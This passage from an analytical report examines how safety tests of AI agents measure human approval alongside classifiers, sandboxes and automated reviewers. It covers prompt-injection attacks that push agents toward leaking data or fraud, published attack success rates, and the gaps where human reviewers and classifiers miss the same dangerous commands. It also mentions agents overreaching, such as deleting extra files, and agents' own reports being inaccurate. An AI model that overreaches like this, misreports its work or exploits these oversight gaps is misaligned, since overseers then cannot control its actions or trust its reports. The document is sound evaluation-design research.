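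A model card cannot cover approval prompts, which are part of the software around the model. Leon Staufer makes a related complaint in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), saying that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model.

Developers document their controls more often than their tests. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments. The Index lists approval requirements under "autonomy and control" and evaluations under "safety", so it can show that an agent has both an approval prompt and a safety evaluation, but not whether the evaluation covered the prompt.

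Staufer and colleagues examined three agents more closely, and each combines oversight with other safeguards differently:

| Agent | Human approval | Other safeguards | Published tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Before sensitive steps such as checkout | A hosted virtual computer with limited network access | Its own system card |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser | None once the task starts | Research on prompt injection, but no documented sandbox | None found |
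| HubSpot Breeze, a builder for business agents | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it | Limits on tools and user roles | An outside security test with no published method or results |

Breeze also shows why it is hard to test human oversight together with other safeguards. HubSpot runs the platform, but its customers decide which actions need approval and who gives it. According to Staufer and colleagues, neither side can fully see or control what the other contributes. HubSpot would need the customer's employees to run a combined test, and the customer could not run one alone because it cannot inspect the model.

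The counts describe what was public on 31 December 2025, and developers may have run tests they never published. Only four companies gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. The Index also predates the models in Anthropic's August tests, so it does not cover newer system cards.

### What researchers measure

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work, such as finding vulnerabilities or testing a network's defences. In 12 of the papers, the agent passes its findings to a person for review, and in another it asks an expert for help. Thirteen of the 100 papers describe a guardrail layer, which is software that constrains, audits or filters the agent's actions.

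The totals match, but only one paper appears on both of the review's lists. It is about an agent that responds to threats in cloud systems. Nie and colleagues say the paper's evaluation covered accuracy, speed and adherence to policy. Those measures would not show how many of the agent's mistakes the person or the guardrail caught.

The 13% for human review also overstates how often people approve actions, because it includes reports and alerts that someone reads afterwards. By a stricter count, in five papers a person must do something at set points, such as run a command or approve an uncertain step. In eight, people monitor the agent or review its overall results.

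Seventy of the 100 papers report no safety measure. Nie and colleagues sort the measures in the other 30 into seven families, including whether the agent stays within its authorised scope and how often attacks succeed. None of the seven covers whether a human reviewer catches errors. Twelve papers compare agents with people, but the people perform the same task as the agent rather than review its work.

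About a quarter of the papers include an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. A combined test applies the same method to safeguards. Researchers can turn off a software safeguard by changing one setting, but to measure the effect of removing human reviewers, they must first recruit and pay some.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found a similar weakness in research on language-model applications generally. They rate the maturity of human oversight as medium. Researchers and regulators widely specify it, and some tools support it, but independent evaluations mostly use simulated conditions. Studies rarely measure how often reviewers override a system in real use, and few test whether oversight intercepts harmful outputs.

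Other safeguards get similarly easy tests. Researchers test guardrails against fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker would adapt. Almost no tests run for long periods or with parts of the system working badly. Such tests matter for combined safeguards because several can fail at once. For example, an outage could disable the automated reviewer and send all its requests to a person who expected only a few that day.

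The review is also mostly about people who read a single output before acting on it, such as a doctor checking a summary. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may finish an action before anyone can review it. They suggest overseeing agents through advance approval and limits on how many actions they can take, along with ways to interrupt them and roll back their work. Studies of doctors reading summaries provide little evidence about how well those measures work.

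### Confirmations in system cards

A system card could report on the full set of safeguards. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT Agent reports evaluations of compliance with usage policies, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They mention the approval at checkout separately, as part of how the product works. Their list is a summary, so the card may also include a test of confirmations that they left out.

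A good score for confirmations could mean any of these:

- The agent asks before most of the actions that need approval.
- Its prompts describe those actions accurately and include what the user needs to judge them.
- Users refuse most of the harmful actions they are asked about.

A developer can measure how often an agent asks for confirmation by running it on prepared tasks, but measuring how people answer requires an experiment with people. If an agent asks before 90% of its harmful actions and users refuse 13.6% of those, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, confirmations would stop about 12% of the harmful actions. A card that reported only the 90% would be accurate but would make confirmations seem much more effective than they are.

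Scores for prompt injection raise the same problem, so a reader needs to know how the developer counted attacks. A developer who counts an attack as stopped once the agent asks for confirmation assumes that the user will refuse, while one who counts it as successful once the agent proposes the harmful step ignores the possibility that the user would have stopped it.

A reader also cannot multiply the separate scores into a result for the whole set, because each test uses its own tasks and attacks. Zhu and Cai regard system cards as good evidence of a system's design, the developer's own tests and the failures it discloses, but as weaker evidence on independent replication, fair comparison and complete denominators. Denominators are especially important for catch rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the agent attempted and how many of them reached the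 safeguard.

### How much a person adds to a classifier

Anthropic published enough counts from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers to work out how far a person and a classifier overlap. The classifier judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that it allowed. The other cells in this table are arithmetic from the published totals:

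| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 937, or 89.0%. To stop the other six, a person would have had to answer every prompt.

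People were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5.2%) than those it blocked (137 of 937, or 14.6%). If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each command were a separate case. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, the evidence that the mistakes are related is weaker.

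A plausible explanation is that people and the classifier both depended on the danger being visible in the command. The project was also not the testers' own, so they had little chance to use the private knowledge that Wang and colleagues consider people's main advantage. A developer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of a customer's data might catch commands that the classifier labels as routine.

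*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can add more than this. Participants fixed 39% of the study's silent defects, all of which the automatic checks had missed. However, the researchers had chosen defects that would pass those checks, and participants had minutes to test each function rather than seconds to answer a prompt.

The missing false alarm rate matters here too, because when either a person or a classifier can block an action, the pair blocks every acceptable action that either would have blocked alone. The six extra catches might have come with hundreds of needlessly blocked actions, or with very few.

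The calculation also does not apply to a person who sees only escalated cases. That person would see fewer requests than the testers did, a larger share of them would be dangerous, and a warning might explain why the software had stopped. These differences could raise the catch rate. But the filter in Yan's experiment did not lead people to block more oversteps, and most people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing unusual even when alerts interrupted them.

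The result would also depend on which decisions the person is allowed to make. Suppose the classifier sends everything it blocks to a person, who can overrule it. If people approved as freely as the testers did, they would release 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and the catch rate would fall from 89.0% to 13.0%. That estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because people would know that the software had flagged these commands, but it shows that adding a person can make a system less safe if the person has the final say. If people could only block more actions, the catch rate could not fall, but they would have to review actions that the classifier had allowed.

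### A prompt-injection test without a human reviewer

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test what automated safeguards add to a model. The firm prepared 72 scenarios in which text planted in outside material was meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts. The attacks had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not tested.

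| | Successful attacks without automated review | Successful attacks with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

For Codex, the added safeguards cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, a drop of about 70%, which is large enough to be informative. But Codex's Auto-review also works with a sandbox. If the "Full Access" mode used for comparison removed both the reviewer and the sandbox, as its name suggests, the test cannot separate their effects.

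Almost no attacks on Claude succeeded even without auto mode. If the 0.09% success rate averages three models with 720 attempts each, it represents about two successful attacks out of 2,160. The zero rate with auto mode on therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Auto mode adds a scan for planted instructions and the classifier, and the published results do not show which of them would have stopped those attacks.

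Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is greater than that figure suggests, because the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. The attacks had also been tuned on an older model, and an attacker who could practise against the current models might do better. Anthropic notes that the test left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions, and that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review.

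No person reviewed any action in this test, so it cannot show whether a user would have stopped some of the 42 attacks that got past Codex's reviewer. The experiment with paid testers did not include prompt injection, so combining the two results would not answer that question either. Answering it would require showing people the actions that the injected agents proposed and the automated reviewer let through.

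### Human oversight in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who includes human approval as one layer of protection in a safety case has to say how much it contributes. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their mistakes are independent.

In Anthropic's data, the classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4%. Multiplying these rates gives 9.5% as the share that would get past both, but the true figure was 10.4%. The error is small only because the testers caught so little. Suppose better reviewers caught 60% of all the dangerous commands, but their catch rate dropped on the classifier's misses in the same proportion as the testers' did. Multiplying the miss rates would give 4.4% as the share that gets through, but the real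 share would be about 8.5%. The safety case would then understate that share by almost half.

Human oversight counts as a tested part of a safety case only if the evidence covers the actions that will reach the reviewer in the finished system, with the same display and workload. A statement that a trained employee approves every high-risk action is evidence of compliance, but it does not show how much harm the employee prevents.

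The evidence can also become outdated, because a new classifier may let through different mistakes and a new model may attempt different actions. A useful safety case would therefore include a list of changes that require another test. It would also include what the developer would do if the person turns out to add very little, such as restricting the agent's permissions or improving the prompts.

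### A test with eight conditions

Researchers could answer most of these questions by testing every combination of human review, automated review and a sandbox, from none to all three, which gives eight conditions. Suppose they test the invoice company's agent, which can pay suppliers, send emails and run shell commands. They build a copy of the company's systems with invented customers and fake money, so that even an agent with no safeguards cannot do real damage.

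When the sandbox is on, the agent works on a separate test database and needs permission to reach anything outside it. When it is off, the agent can directly reach the copy's main database, email and payment tools. The automated reviewer checks any action that would change something outside the sandbox or, if there is no sandbox, any action that would change something. If only human review is on, a person decides on those actions. If both kinds of review are on, the automated reviewer blocks the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the person.

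| Human review | Automated review | Sandbox | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | How much harm the agent does with no added safeguards |
| On | Off | Off | What a person prevents alone |
| Off | On | Off | What the automated reviewer prevents alone |
| Off | Off | On | What the sandbox prevents alone |
| On | On | Off | Whether the two reviewers catch different problems |
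| On | Off | On | Whether a person does better with fewer requests |
| Off | On | On | What the software prevents without a person |
| On | On | On | What the complete set prevents |

A human reviewer's added effect is the harm rate with only the two software safeguards on, minus the harm rate with the reviewer added. This effect could be small even if reviewers do well alone. For example, a reviewer might cut the harm rate from 40% to 16% with no other safeguard, but only from 5% to 4.8% with the software on. The reviewer would then be capable but have few harmful actions left to catch. If adding a reviewer raised the harm rate, the likely cause would be the reviewer approving uncertain actions that the software would otherwise have blocked.

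The choice of harmful actions could determine the result. Clearly dangerous commands, like those in Anthropic's experiment, favor a classifier, so the test should also include subtler overreach, such as deleting extra files while tidying a folder, and prompt injection through forged invoices. A third group should contain actions whose harm depends on something only the user knows, such as the owner's decision to withhold payment from the printing firm. Researchers would tell participants about that decision beforehand, since a real clerk might have heard about it, and report the results for each group separately.

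They should measure at least the following:

- **Harm that happened.** They should count it from the final state of the databases and accounts, weighted by severity, because the agent's own report may be wrong.
- **Useful work.** They should record completed tasks and wrongly blocked actions. Nie and colleagues describe a benchmark called AgentDojo that scores both the user's task and the attacker's goal, which exposes a safeguard that looks safe only because the agent stops working.
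- **The cost to people.** This includes the number of requests, the time spent on them, and how the catch rate changes during a shift.
- **What happened after a refusal.** The agent may find a safe route, give up, or try something worse.
- **Recovery.** A deletion that someone reverses in a minute does less damage than one that nobody notices for a week.

Even when automated review is off, the classifier could silently judge each action without affecting it. Researchers could then see which mistakes it shared with the person, as in Anthropic's data, and compare that overlap with the results when the two worked together. Any difference would suggest that the classifier's presence had changed how the person or the agent behaved.

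The number of harmful actions a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 11% get past the software, as in Anthropic's experiment with a classifier. Detecting whether a person halves that rate would take about 390 harmful actions in each of the two conditions, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a gain as small as the 0.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data would take roughly 46,000 in each. Either study would need more than this because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify paying for the reviewer.

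A company that would never run its agent without a sandbox could leave the sandbox on and test only four conditions. It would need to assign reviewers at random and run the test for several weeks so that fatigue and familiarity can develop. The test would show whether the company's own reviewers stop anything that its software misses, but not what the sandbox contributes.
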